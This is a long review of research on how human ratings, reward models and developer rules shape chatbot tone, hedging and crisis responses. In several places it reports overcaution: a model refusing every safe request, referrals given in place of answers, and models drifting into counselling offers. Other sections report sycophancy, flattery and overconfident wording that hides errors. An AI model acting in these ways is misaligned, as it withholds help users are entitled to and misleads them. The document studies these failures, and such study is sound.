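*Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) is the fullest study of how raters respond to hedges on facts. The researchers gave nine models from the GPT, Llama 2 and Claude families 284 multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, using 49 prompts. The models seldom expressed confidence or doubt unless a prompt encouraged it. Across the prompts that asked for reasoning, confidence or both, 20% of answers contained a strengthener, such as "I'm certain", and 14% a weakener, such as "I'm not sure". Answers with strengtheners were right only 53% of the time and those with weakeners 32%, compared with 25% for guessing.

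Zhou and colleagues compared models at different stages of training to find out where this confidence came from. In the GPT-3 family, the base model and the model with supervised fine-tuning used more weakeners than strengtheners, while the model with RLHF used more strengtheners. The Llama 2 base models and finished chat models differed in the same way. Only the GPT-3 comparison separates RLHF from supervised fine-tuning, so the evidence that RLHF caused the change comes mainly from three models made by one company.

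They then tested a public reward model from the OpenAssistant project on questions about capital cities, with replies using 30 common phrasings. Plain replies scored 4.03 on average, those with strengtheners 0.82, and those with weakeners −1.86. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the 5.89-point gap between plain and weakened replies implies that the plain reply would win about 99.7% of comparisons.

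The annotators' own choices were far less lopsided. Zhou and colleagues looked at four comparison datasets used to train this reward model, including Anthropic's. Weakeners appeared in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of chosen ones. In direct comparisons, annotators chose weakened texts 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than strengthened ones. They also chose plain texts 9% more often than strengthened ones.

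The reward model therefore seems to have turned raters' mild dislike into near-certain rejection. Part of the difference may come from the test itself. The replies about capitals differed in little besides the phrase, while real replies differ in many ways at once, which dilutes the effect of any one phrase.

Some annotators may also have rejected hedged texts because the answers were wrong, rather than because of the hedging. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, hedged answers were wrong more often than confident ones, and the same may have been true of the texts that annotators compared. The counts of chosen and rejected texts are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

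#### Confident wording hides errors

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, came closer to separating them by deliberately varying the tone. They had models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides under hidden instructions, including one to be authoritative and persuasive and another to be cautious, defensive and uncertain. Separate groups of crowdworkers rated each text's quality, marked its errors and judged how assertive it was. To estimate the true error rates, the researchers checked a sample of 300 texts for each type of error themselves.

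The crowdworkers missed many factual errors, and they missed more of them in assertive texts. Cautious texts contained fewer factual errors, by the researchers' count, than texts written without any instruction about tone, apparently because they were shorter and made fewer claims, but the crowdworkers thought they contained more.

Quality ratings rose with assertiveness (correlation 0.68). Hosking and colleagues point out that causation could run either way, because good writing may sound more assertive. The cautious instruction also raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%, although the error analysis excluded refusals. Still, annotators who cannot spot errors in a confident text will reward confidence whether or not it is justified.

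In another part of the study, the researchers measured how much each kind of error lowered a text's overall rating. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it the most, and factual errors lowered it much less. This puts hedging at a disadvantage, because raters mark down a cautious reply that stops short of answering much more than a confident reply that is wrong.

Hosking and colleagues also found that Llama 2 13B Chat, which Meta had trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than other models whose texts received the same quality ratings. They called this preliminary evidence that human feedback raises assertiveness more than quality. But they compared this one model with only a few others, which differed from it in many respects.

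#### What people do with hedged and confident answers

Raters' dislike of hedges would matter less if people ignored hedges. Zhou and colleagues tested whether they do, using a trivia game about national capitals that few participants would know. An AI agent offered an answer, and participants decided whether to rely on it or look the answer up later.

In the first experiment, 25 people saw only the opening words of Marvin's answers, such as "I think it's". They relied on Marvin nearly 90% of the time after a strengthener and chose to look up the answer about 90% of the time after a weakener. They also relied on Marvin nearly 90% of the time after plain openings such as "The answer is", so they treated answers with no expression of confidence as confident ones.

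In the other experiments, three new groups of 25 played 50 rounds each and learned after every round whether they had decided well. Relying on Marvin earned a point if he was right and lost one if he was wrong, and looking up the answer earned nothing. Marvin's wording differed between the groups:

- **Calibrated.** Strengtheners always came with correct answers and weakeners with wrong ones. Participants soon learned this and decided correctly 97% of the time.
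- **Overconfident.** Five of the first 20 answers were wrong but confidently worded. Participants relied on such answers 73% of the time. They averaged 76% in the early rounds and only 86% in the later ones, although Marvin's wording was accurate by then.
- **Underconfident.** Five of the first 20 answers were right but hedged. Participants averaged 66% in the early rounds and recovered to 98% afterwards.

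Overconfidence did more lasting damage than underconfidence. It also made hedges less effective as warnings. Participants in the overconfident group relied on hedged answers 9% of the time, compared with 3% in the first experiment, even though every hedged answer they saw was wrong.

The groups were small, all participants were in the United States, and the researchers excluded the lowest-scoring 20% to screen out people who weren't trying. The game also removed other clues, such as participants' own knowledge. Within those limits, people used accurate hedges very well. A reward model that penalises all hedges trains the assistant to withhold information users could act on.

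### Agreement, cheerfulness and polish

Raters' preferences also help to explain validation. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, studied 15,000 comparisons from the helpfulness part of Anthropic's early data. They had GPT-4 compare the replies in each pair on 23 features, including how truthful, empathetic, polite and authoritative they were. They then fitted a statistical model to predict the annotators' choices from these judgements. It was right on 71.3% of new pairs, about as accurate as a large preference model trained on the same data.

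Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the best predictors of a win, though an authoritative manner was a better predictor in some versions of the analysis. Truthful replies were also more likely to win. No single feature changed the chance of winning by more than about six percentage points, which is close to the five-point tilt in the worked example.

In this data the annotator was also the user, so a reply that matched the user's views matched the annotator's own. In a second experiment, Sharma and colleagues collected 266 common misconceptions and gave crowdworkers two replies to each, one that corrected the mistake with an explanation and one that agreed with it persuasively. The crowdworkers did not necessarily share the misconception, and they could not look anything up. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception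 was harder to recognise. This result is more about how well people detect persuasive falsehoods than how much they like agreement.

The preference model behind Claude 2 had a similar weakness. On the hardest misconceptions, it preferred a reply that agreed with the misconception over a correction with an explanation 45% of the time, and over a correction without one 95% of the time. The second comparison was uneven because people had written the unexplained corrections, while the agreeing replies were the best of 4,096 attempts, chosen by another preference model.

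Anthropic's optimisation against this preference model did not always increase sycophancy, so the worked example has limits. During the reinforcement learning of Claude 2, the assistant increasingly adjusted its feedback to suit the user's opinion of a text and repeated users' mistakes about who wrote a poem. But when Sharma and colleagues used the same preference model to pick the best of up to 32 replies from an earlier Claude model, the selected replies repeated users' mistakes less and gave in less to their wrong suggestions. The preference model rewarded truthfulness and other qualities as well as agreement, and the balance between them varied with the task and the method. Some of this sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began.

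#### Votes from ordinary users

LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, is a public website where users compare two models' replies and vote for one. Its data matter here because the voters are not following a company's instructions. In 2024 Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added measures of style to the Bradley–Terry model behind the site's rankings:

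P(A preferred to B) = σ( β_A − β_B + γ · z ),

where β_A and β_B now stand for the strength of the two models, z for differences in style and γ for the weight that voters give to them. Length had by far the largest weight, followed by formatting such as headings, bold text and lists. With style taken into account, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell in the rankings, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose.

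A later analysis by Arena, as the site is now called, added emojis and tone. An AI model sorted the replies into five tones, from very negative to very positive. "Positive" meant friendly, supportive and slightly cheerful. Very positive replies beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Neutral replies lost to every tone except mildly negative. Very negative replies beat neutral ones 54% of the time, which Arena attributed to users who had asked a chatbot to insult them.

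Both analyses are observational. Better models may also be more cheerful or write longer answers, and controlling for style does not rule that out. But a calm, factual tone evidently does not win votes, which is a plausible source of the default voice's cheerfulness. OpenAI's April 2025 update used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which are the same kind of casual judgement.

#### When the reward model exaggerates or invents a preference

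In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues compared human preferences with those of reward models and AI judges (general-purpose models that developers use in place of human raters). They rewrote replies to be longer, more list-like, more technical, more flattering or vaguer, changing as little else as possible. For each trait, three people judged each of 100 pairs of replies. Four reward models and three AI judges then judged the same pairs.

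The reward models' choices matched people's fairly well on lists, which both favoured. On jargon and vagueness, the models disagreed with the human majority more than half the time, because they favoured these traits much more than people did. Across all five traits, a trait's presence correlated at +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's.

The training data partly explains this. When only one of two replies in the data used jargon, annotators chose that reply 54.4% of the time. This preference is almost the same size as the one in the worked example, but here the reward model exaggerates it before reinforcement learning begins. The two steps can compound. When a reward model overstates a slight preference, reinforcement learning starts from a larger gap and magnifies it exponentially.

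Flattery followed a different pattern, with people choosing the flattering reply about half the time and reward models choosing it slightly less often. The three AI judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, chose it roughly 75–85% of the time. Replacing human raters with AI judges could make an assistant more flattering, even though human raters are often blamed for the flattery. However, the flattery in the rewritten replies was crude, such as calling a user's question about exercise "insightful", and people may react differently to subtler praise.

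Bharadwaj and colleagues also tried to correct the reward models by training them on extra pairs in which the reply with the unwanted trait was always the rejected one. The models' disagreement with people fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but rose from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. The reward models already favored flattery less than people did, and the correction widened that gap.

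### Why assistants still hedge

Cheng and colleagues found that models giving personal advice still use indirect language far more than people do. This is surprising if raters penalize doubt and training magnifies the penalty, because assistants should then have stopped hedging. One explanation is that hedging declined on questions of fact, where raters dislike it, but persisted on questions of value and risk, where raters or written rules favor it.

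The part about facts has the most direct support. Zhou and colleagues found that, on factual questions, models with RLHF used strengtheners more than weakeners, while earlier versions did the opposite. OpenAI, however, informally observed that InstructGPT hedged too much.

The best evidence on values comes from *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026). The researchers analysed seven collections of preference data without deciding in advance which traits to look for. For each collection, a program called a sparse autoencoder learned 32 features and used a handful of them to describe the difference between two replies. A language model then put each feature into words. The researchers estimated how much each feature changed a reply's chance of being preferred when both replies were the same length.

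Their collections include Anthropic's data; PRISM, in which people from many backgrounds talked to 21 models about contested subjects; Community Alignment, in which one model wrote several replies with deliberately different values; and Reddit comments with their votes. The researchers removed questions with objectively correct answers, so the figures below concern hedging where opinions can differ:

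| Collection | Trait of the reply | Change in win rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Expresses uncertainty or deflects the question | −14 |
| PRISM | Expresses uncertainty instead of answering | −10 |
| PRISM | Will not give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
| PRISM | Asserts a definite opinion | −8 |
| PRISM | Neutral, formal tone without partisan language | +9 |
| LMArena | Cautious, noncommittal framing | −21 |
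| Community Alignment | Says the answer depends on the person's circumstances | +1 |
| Reddit | Gives a definite answer | +8 |

Raters penalised uncertainty even on questions without a correct answer, so their preferences do not divide neatly between facts and values. On the contested topics in PRISM, however, raters preferred a neutral discussion and disliked both refusals and firm opinions. Unlike votes on LMArena and Reddit, these choices would train a model to engage with the question and present several sides, which is the usual form of hedging on values.

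Raters seem to dislike a hedge most when it replaces an answer. "I'm not sure" with nothing after it is unhelpful on any subject. "It depends on your budget", followed by a suggestion for each case, lowers a response's rating little or not at all. This distinction explains more of the results in the table than the distinction between facts and values does, but it is an interpretation that Movva and colleagues did not test. They also caution that their features are correlated with people's choices and may not have caused them.

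Raters give hedges on risk the weakest support. In Anthropic's data, replies that went along with a violent or illegal request had a win rate 14 points lower than replies that refused. In PKU-SafeRLHF, a collection built to teach safety, fulfilling a harmful request lowered the win rate by 34 points. On LMArena, however, refusing lowered it by 31 points, and many of the requests were for sexual or otherwise unsafe material. These figures compare refusing with complying and don't measure the effect of adding a caveat. The closest thing to a risk hedge in the results is cautionary advice on Reddit, which made no difference to the vote.

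Conflicting preferences like these can strongly affect a model. When Movva and colleagues trained a small reward model on LMArena votes, it chose the safe reply on only 8.9% of the safety questions in a standard test, compared with 25% by chance. After they reversed the 1,000 votes that most clearly favored unsafe replies, the score rose to 46.2% with no measurable loss on other skills. Unlike most evidence on preference data, this result comes from an intervention. It shows that a developer's decision about which votes to keep can outweigh the voters' preferences.

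So hedges about risk probably survived because developers asked for them, as Anthropic did in its instructions to annotators. *Curbside Chatbots* found many referrals to professionals but few disclaimers in answers about mental health, which is consistent with this. Raters disliked statements about being an AI, which resemble disclaimers. In the collection used for Tülu 3, replies in which the model described itself as an AI with certain abilities or limits had a win rate 20 points lower, and in PRISM, replies that did not mention being an AI had a win rate 8 points higher. Raters' preferences may have helped remove the disclaimers while developers' instructions kept the referrals, but no experiment has separated the two influences.

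A direct test would give the same raters hedged and unhedged versions of replies to questions about facts, values and risks, keeping the content the same and varying the instructions. Hosking and colleagues varied tone but not the type of question. Movva and colleagues left out factual questions and Zhou and colleagues concentrated on them, but the studies also differ in their raters, models and methods, which complicates any comparison between them.

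Even on facts, hedging may have changed form more than it disappeared. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested vagueness mostly on questions about research in language technology, where a specific answer is clearly better. The reward models still favored replies with many general claims over replies with a few precise ones. The researchers suggest raters penalize vague statements less because they are harder to prove wrong. A model trained this way can drop "I think" and "perhaps" and sound confident while still making few precise claims.

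## Rules for harmful requests and users in distress

Hedges about risk may have survived because developers asked for them, often through written rules for responding to users who want something harmful or who may be in danger. Starting in 2022, Anthropic and then OpenAI published methods that use an AI model instead of human annotators to check replies against such rules. Under these methods, a reply can score higher if it includes a kind or apologetic sentence.

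### Constitutional AI and its stock reassurance

Constitutional AI, Anthropic's 2022 remedy for its earlier assistant's evasiveness, uses human judgements only for helpfulness and leaves harm to an AI. Its first stage produces better demonstrations:

1. A model trained only to be helpful answers a message meant to provoke a harmful reply. In one example, a user wants to get into a neighbor's wifi and the model recommends an app for it.
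2. The model receives a written principle and criticises its own reply in light of it.
3. The model rewrites the reply to remove the problem.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat, for four revisions in all, each with a principle drawn at random from a list of 16.
5. Anthropic trains a base model on the revisions, mixed with ordinary helpful replies.

In the second stage, the new model writes two replies to each harmful message. A separate feedback model reads both replies and one principle, then answers a multiple-choice question about which reply is better. The probabilities it assigns to the two options become preference data. Anthropic collected 182,831 of these AI comparisons about harm and combined them with 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness. It then trained a preference model on the combined data and used it for reinforcement learning, as usual.

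Under one of the principles, the better reply is the one that a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give. Politeness therefore counted towards harmlessness, and a friendly sentence could decide which of two equally safe replies was preferred.

Bai and colleagues found that too much training against this preference model made some replies too harsh and added boilerplate to others. Overtrained models might use phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" in reply to most hostile prompts. When asked whether white people are superior to other races, one model called the idea completely false and deeply harmful. It then said it understood why the user might wonder, told them "You are valued and worthy exactly as you are", and offered to listen if they wanted to talk.

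The reply takes a firm stance and its opening answers the question, but nothing in the question suggests a user in distress. Bai and colleagues described the problem as Goodharting, which means optimizing an imperfect measure so hard that it stops tracking what it was meant to measure. Reassurance fits almost any hostile message, so it may have been an easy way to raise the score. Bai and colleagues did not test which principle or part of the data produced the phrase.

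The 14 conversations that shaped Anthropic's first assistant are probably not a direct cause. For this project, Anthropic no longer built them into the model before reinforcement learning, because this had helped little. They could still have had some influence through the human comparisons, which dated from the earlier period.

Bai and colleagues reworded some principles to discourage over-reactive or accusatory replies, and found that drawing on all 16 principles gave more robust scores than using a single one. When the feedback model reasoned step by step before choosing, it usually gave its choice a probability near 100%, so they limited its probabilities to between 40% and 60% to make the preference data less certain.

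The Bradley–Terry formula gives a rough estimate of this limit's effect. A 99% preference corresponds to a score gap of ln(99/1) ≈ 4.6, and a 60% preference to a gap of ln(60/40) ≈ 0.4. A stock phrase that the feedback model reliably favored would therefore earn less than a tenth of the advantage it would have without the limit. The researchers judged the improvement by reading replies and reported no count of how often the reassurance appeared before and after.

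### How a question about immortality led to an offer of counselling

A year later, Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023) followed a similar change step by step in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*. They wanted to know whether one principle, roughly "do what's best for humanity", could replace a long list of specific ones. They worried mainly that models might express a desire for power or self-preservation.

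They trained two versions of a large model under this principle. For one, the preference data included human judgements of helpfulness. For the other, it contained only AI judgements about what was good for humanity. The second version often began its replies with "I am not designed to" or "I am not qualified to". To see how this developed, the researchers compared its answers at different points in reinforcement learning. One question was whether it would choose immortality or limitless power:

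| Training steps | Reply |
|---|---|
| 0 | Chooses immortality and gives reasons |
| 100 | Still prefers immortality, but adds that the question has no right answer |
| 250 | Declines to choose, says it has no desires of its own, and thanks the user for asking |
| 400 | Declines, and recommends consulting family, friends, doctors, lawyers and counselors |
| 500 | Declines, recommends trusted people or mental health professionals, and offers counselling resources |

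The model at step 0 had already had 250 steps of training for helpfulness. Across the training steps, in responses to the same playful question, a hedge on values appears first, then a disclaimer, then a referral, and finally an offer suited to someone in distress.

The other published example showed the same change. The model was asked what it would do if it were invisible in a high school. At step 0 it suggested plenty of mischief, but by step 500 it was offering support hotlines.

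Kundu and colleagues thought the model was at its best around step 250 and overtrained after that. They hypothesised that this happened mainly because the preference model lacked helpfulness data. This makes sense, because a reply isn't penalised for avoiding the question if the score doesn't measure whether it answered. Similarly, Anthropic had earlier found that exaggerated referrals to therapy declined after it added more ordinary requests to the training. The version with helpfulness data generally gave more nuanced replies, though it too denied having preferences of its own.

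Two conversations cannot show how common the habit was, and the researchers did not isolate its cause. The preference model behind these replies was trained without human comparisons, so the habit could have arisen at this stage without human raters favoring sympathy or caution, although the model had already learned from human feedback.

### OpenAI's rules for apologies

OpenAI tried to control the wording of refusals more precisely. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) argued that annotators with vague instructions fall back on their own biases, which can make a model too cautious or judgmental. In one experiment, some annotators ranking replies about self-harm favored those that gave a US suicide hotline number, which would not have helped users in other countries.

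Even with detailed instructions for annotators, the first model that OpenAI trained on human safety data for this project refused every safe request in the evaluation. Annotators had rated refusals of dangerous requests highly, but only a third of the data on safe requests contained a refusal with a low rating. As a result, the reward model was trained on three times as many good refusals as bad ones. Safety data made up just 1% of its training data, but the imbalance was enough to cause these refusals. OpenAI added bad refusals to the data and trained a second model, which became the human-feedback baseline.

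#### What the rules required

Mu and colleagues broke good behavior down into simple statements that another model, the grader, could check. A request for criminal advice called for a short, flat refusal. A user who expressed a wish to self-harm, or asked for instructions, was to receive a gentler reply:

| Element of the reply | Criminal advice | Self-harm |
|---|---|---|
| Short apology | Required | No rule |
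| Apology that acknowledges the user's feelings | No rule | Required |
| Encouragement to seek professional help | Undesired | Required |
| Disclaimer | No rule | Desired |
| Links or other specific resources | No rule | Preferably absent |
| Judgmental language | Unacceptable | Unacceptable |

The policy's example of an "empathetic apology" is "I'm really sorry to hear that you're feeling this way". Another rule penalizes responses that claim human emotions, such as "I'm really bummed to hear you say that". The two sentences are close in meaning, but the first sounds much more like a professional. OpenAI described the policy as a simplified example that did not reflect its real one, so it doesn't specify ChatGPT's voice, but it does show that OpenAI's researchers treated an apology for someone's feelings as something to define, detect and reward.

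#### How the reward works

The total reward for a reply c to a message p is

R_tot(p, c) = R_rm(p, c) + Σ w_i φ_i(p, c).

R_rm is the score from an ordinary reward model, which in the main experiment was trained only on judgements of helpfulness. Most of the features φ_i are the grader's estimates of the probability that a particular statement about the reply is true, such as "contains an empathetic apology". The others are probabilities that the reply belongs to a broader class, such as "ideal". Each w_i is the weight of φ_i.

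To set the weights, OpenAI generated four replies to each request, ranging from ideal to unacceptable. For each pair of a better and a worse reply, the fitting procedure reduces

max(0, 1 + R_tot(worse) − R_tot(better)),

which reaches zero once the better reply leads by at least one point. There are so few weights that an ordinary laptop can fit them in minutes.

Suppose the empathetic apology had a weight of 0.5, and the grader put the probability that it was present at 95% for one reply and 5% for another. The first reply would gain 0.45 points more than the second. In a Bradley–Terry reward model, a gap of that size means annotators prefer the first reply about 61% of the time. The weight is invented, but the example shows that a rule can raise a reply's reward as much as a moderate human preference would, and reinforcement learning then amplifies both in the same way.

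#### Results

OpenAI's researchers compared three large models without knowing which model had written each reply:

| Training | Replies without disallowed content | Safe requests not refused | Combined score (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| With human safety data | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| With rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

The model trained with human safety data was the safest but refused far more harmless requests, including one about the best strategy for stealing a base in baseball. Rule-based rewards gave the best balance, though the model trained with them was somewhat less safe. On unsafe requests from real chatbot users, an automated check found no disallowed content in 96.0% of the rule-trained model's replies, compared with 99.8% for the human-feedback baseline.

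The rules were less successful at producing the prescribed style. In tests of smaller models, the rule-trained model refused in the ideal style 76.7% of the time, compared with 93.8% for the human-feedback baseline. The gentler replies about self-harm were also poor at first, but improved when OpenAI included more such requests in training. The rules did have a clear advantage in limiting expressions of care to suitable conversations, because they rewarded encouragement to seek help in one kind of conversation and discouraged it in another. Annotators' general preference for caution would blur that distinction.

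### OpenAI's work with clinicians

In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI in California, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged and validated their son's most harmful thoughts. OpenAI has denied responsibility for his death. Seven more lawsuits over harm to ChatGPT users followed in November.

On 2 September, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced plans to send sensitive conversations to reasoning models, which work through a problem before replying, and to add parental controls. The company said this work was already under way, so the lawsuit may have affected its timing or publicity more than the decision to do it.

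A month later OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model, on 3 October according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners had helped by writing ideal replies, rating models' replies or advising on the approach. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives these figures:

| | Psychosis or mania | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance on AI |
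|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly users showing possible signs | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| Estimated fall in undesired replies in real use | 65% | 65% | about 80% |
| Score on OpenAI's automated test, before and after | 27% → 92% | 77% → 91% | 50% → 97% |
| Fall in undesired replies compared with GPT-4o, as judged by clinicians | 39% | 52% | 42% |

For suicide, the first row counts only users whose conversations contained explicit signs of planning or intent. The second and third rows compare the update with the GPT-5 version of August 2025. Their scores measure compliance with OpenAI's own definitions of a good reply in conversations the company chose for their difficulty, so they do not describe typical use. The clinicians' ratings are a useful outside check and show smaller gains, but their baseline was a different model. Clinicians also agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time about whether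 a reply was desirable, so even expert ratings leave considerable uncertainty about the right wording.

One of OpenAI's sample replies, to a user who believes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts, contradicts the belief outright: "No aircraft or outside force can steal or insert your thoughts." The rest of the reply is therapeutic in tone. It thanks the user for sharing, assures them that feeling targeted "doesn't mean you're 'crazy'", offers a breathing exercise, suggests a professional or a trusted friend, and says "You are not alone in this conversation."

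Here the reassurance has a purpose, because a frightened person may well fear being called crazy, and a bare contradiction could end the conversation. The later line "you're not broken", from GPT-5.2 Instant's reply about dating, has the same form but addresses a fear the user had not expressed. Training for conversations with frightened users may have led to the line in the dating reply, but OpenAI has published no experiment that confirms this.

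### How models answer suicidal disclosures

Since January 2026, California has required companion chatbots to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. General-purpose chatbots now almost always do this too, at least in tests. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (Nepal, Heo and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 chatbots in 2,550 scripted conversations. A simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts, declined outside help each time the chatbot recommended it, up to ten times, and then changed the subject to medieval history. Every conversation included a referral, and in 99.7% it came in the first reply.

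The chatbots differed greatly after the user declined. On average, Gemini 3.7 Flash went on recommending help through 9.94 of the ten refusals, and Claude Opus 5.5 through 0.01. These are the figures for three of the models:

| | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Sol | Gemini 3.7 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies after a refusal that urged outside help | 2.6% | 82.6% | 99.9% |
| Replies after a refusal that asked about the user's safety | 100% | 97.0% | 2.0% |
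| Replies after a refusal that offered to keep talking | 100% | 97.7% | 0.7% |
| Conversations with a new referral after the change of subject | 76.0% | 82.7% | 99.3% |

Chatbots that stopped recommending help sooner were more likely to present themselves as the user's support (rank correlation −0.80). When the simulated user preferred to keep talking, Claude Opus 5 replied, "Okay. I'm here, and I'm not going anywhere." Although this sounds caring, suicide-prevention training for laypeople aims to connect the person to help rather than take its place. It also teaches them to find out what is stopping the person from seeking help. Chatbots asked about this in only 2.0% of the 8,818 replies where they urged outside help.

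Nepal and colleagues do not claim to know how persistent a chatbot should be. They found that the newer model persisted less in all five pairs of consecutive versions, but they could not tell why from their data. Their simulated user had no personal history and repeated fixed lines, and the tests bypassed the consumer apps, which may add instructions and safeguards.

Records of real conversations are less reassuring. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined chat logs in which users expressed suicidal or self-harm thoughts in 69 cases. The chatbot acknowledged the painful feelings in 66.2% of these cases, and discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help in 56.4%. The rates may not hold for other users because the sample is small and comes from unusually troubled conversations, though these are also the conversations where failing to refer someone to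 help matters most.

#### Compassion without enough action

A referral and a kind tone do not make a reply adequate. For Rein, Oathout and colleagues (2026), in *DistressBench*, clinicians wrote the users' side of 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm and specified what a good reply to each should contain. A panel of AI judges, checked against clinicians' own judgements, then scored 25 models. The median model met these shares of the clinicians' weighted criteria:

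| Quality of the reply | Median model | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Avoids moralising | 98.2% | 99.2% |
| Avoids harmful content | 94.5% | 97.0% |
| Shows compassion | 85.2% | 96.9% |
| Recognises the crisis | 82.5% | 93.3% |
| Gives suitable resources | 70.3% | 86.6% |
| Calms the situation | 46.0% | 74.6% |
| Includes safety disclaimers | 8.3% | 84.6% |

Models did best at avoiding harm and sounding kind, and worse at taking useful steps. In 35.3% of the conversations where a model fully recognised the crisis, it missed at least one resource or safety step that the clinicians wanted. Most of these conversations still offered some route to human help. This is compatible with the nearly universal referrals in Nepal and colleagues' study, which counted any recommendation of outside help, whereas Rein and colleagues looked for the particular help each situation required.

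The score for disclaimers was low. Disclaimers had become rare in the mental health replies that *Curbside Chatbots* examined, and many users would be glad not to see them, but clinicians often wanted the model to state its limits in a crisis.

Warmth can make a reply worse. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) includes a simulated conversation in which Grok 4.3 gave crisis lines to a teenage girl and validated her suicidal thinking in the same reply. That reply could have passed a check for compassion or for a hotline number. Acknowledging that her pain was real would have been safe, but the reply also endorsed a harmful belief.

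#### Refusing to engage

Some models instead treat a disclosure like a harmful request. *Risk and Refusal* (Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues, 2026) tested eight mostly small models on social media posts about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Phi-4-mini refused to engage with 21–28% of the posts, depending on the collection, and Llama 3.1 8B refused roughly 10–19%. Most of the others rarely refused. In the models that refused most, the researchers found that the internal mechanism for declining harmful requests in general also contributed to these refusals.

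Telling a model that a post expressed suicidal thoughts generally made it more willing to engage, but not safer. On Reddit posts, the share of replies with at least one risky feature rose significantly for four of the eight models. These features included ignoring the person's distress, giving inaccurate information and agreeing uncritically.

A protocol written with clinicians worked much better. Its instructions covered how to acknowledge a disclosure, ask about immediate safety and suggest suitable support, and they varied with the level of concern. With the protocol alone, models produced significantly fewer risky replies in 22 of 24 comparisons, and the models that had refused most often now refused less. When models received both the protocol and the information about the post, the share of risky replies to the Reddit posts fell from 18–64% to 2–3%.

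This experiment is the best evidence here that rules about care can improve replies, because the same models answered the same posts with and without the rules. But the protocol changed much more than tone, and another AI model judged the results. The experiment did not test whether the replies would help people in crisis.

### When caution spreads to ordinary questions

Careful wording is easiest to justify when a user has given some sign of danger. Acknowledging distress, asking about safety and suggesting help take a few sentences, while someone could die if the assistant misses a real crisis. A developer can therefore reasonably accept many unnecessary expressions of concern to reach one user who needs help.

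How often a model's concern is misplaced depends on how rare the danger is. OpenAI estimated that 0.05% of ChatGPT messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, which is 500 in a million. Suppose a model recognised 95% of these and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest. It would respond with concern to 475 messages that called for it and about 9,995 that did not, so more than 95% of its concerned responses would be false alarms. These error rates are invented, but any realistic rates would lead to many false alarms. OpenAI makes the same general point by comparing its detection problem to testing for a rare disease.

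*Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, a review of 11 studies, found that chatbots broadly agreed with experts about very high and very low suicide risk but consistently failed to tell intermediate levels apart. A cautious developer will want the model to show concern in these unclear cases, but the model can easily start doing the same in clear ones.

A needless "I'm sorry you're going through this" before a full answer wastes a moment and may sound condescending. A referral in place of an answer does more harm because it withholds something the user needs. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (2026), a primer, describes a 2025 comparison in which Gemini would not directly answer how many people die by suicide in the United States each year. ChatGPT declined to say where someone with suicidal thoughts could find the best online resources, which withheld the help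 its caution was supposed to promote.

For *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps*, Cantor, Huang and colleagues (2026) put 30 questions about suicide to five chatbots, 100 times each through the public app and 100 times each through the interface that software developers use. Clinicians had rated how risky a direct answer to each question would be. When the risk was rated highest, the chatbots answered directly 4.6% of the time through the apps and 24.8% of the time through the developer interface.

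For questions rated medium risk or lower, the study's totals imply that about 84% of app replies and 93% of replies through the developer interface were direct. So the apps blocked more of the dangerous answers but also gave fewer direct answers to safer questions. The drop for safer questions is hard to measure exactly because some indirect replies were failed searches, not caution. The gap suggests that companies add part of this caution around the model, for instance through system prompts or filters.

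OpenAI has tried to make ChatGPT's caution more selective. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes training ChatGPT to use earlier signs of danger when interpreting a later request, "without overreacting in ordinary conversations". For rare, serious cases, a separate model also writes short notes about relevant earlier conversations. In OpenAI's tests of long conversations, safe replies improved by 50% in cases of suicide and self-harm. In everyday chats, users showed no meaningful preference between replies written with and without the notes. This comparison did not test whether ChatGPT's ordinary replies already contained more concern than users wanted.

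## Company style guides and the corrections of 2025 and 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic each publish a long document on how their models should behave, including their tone. Anthropic published its constitution for Claude in January 2026. OpenAI first published its Model Spec in May 2024 and has revised it many times. Both documents describe goals that the models often fail to meet. Between April 2025 and October 2026, OpenAI changed ChatGPT's manner about ten times, often because users had complained.

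### What the two documents ask for

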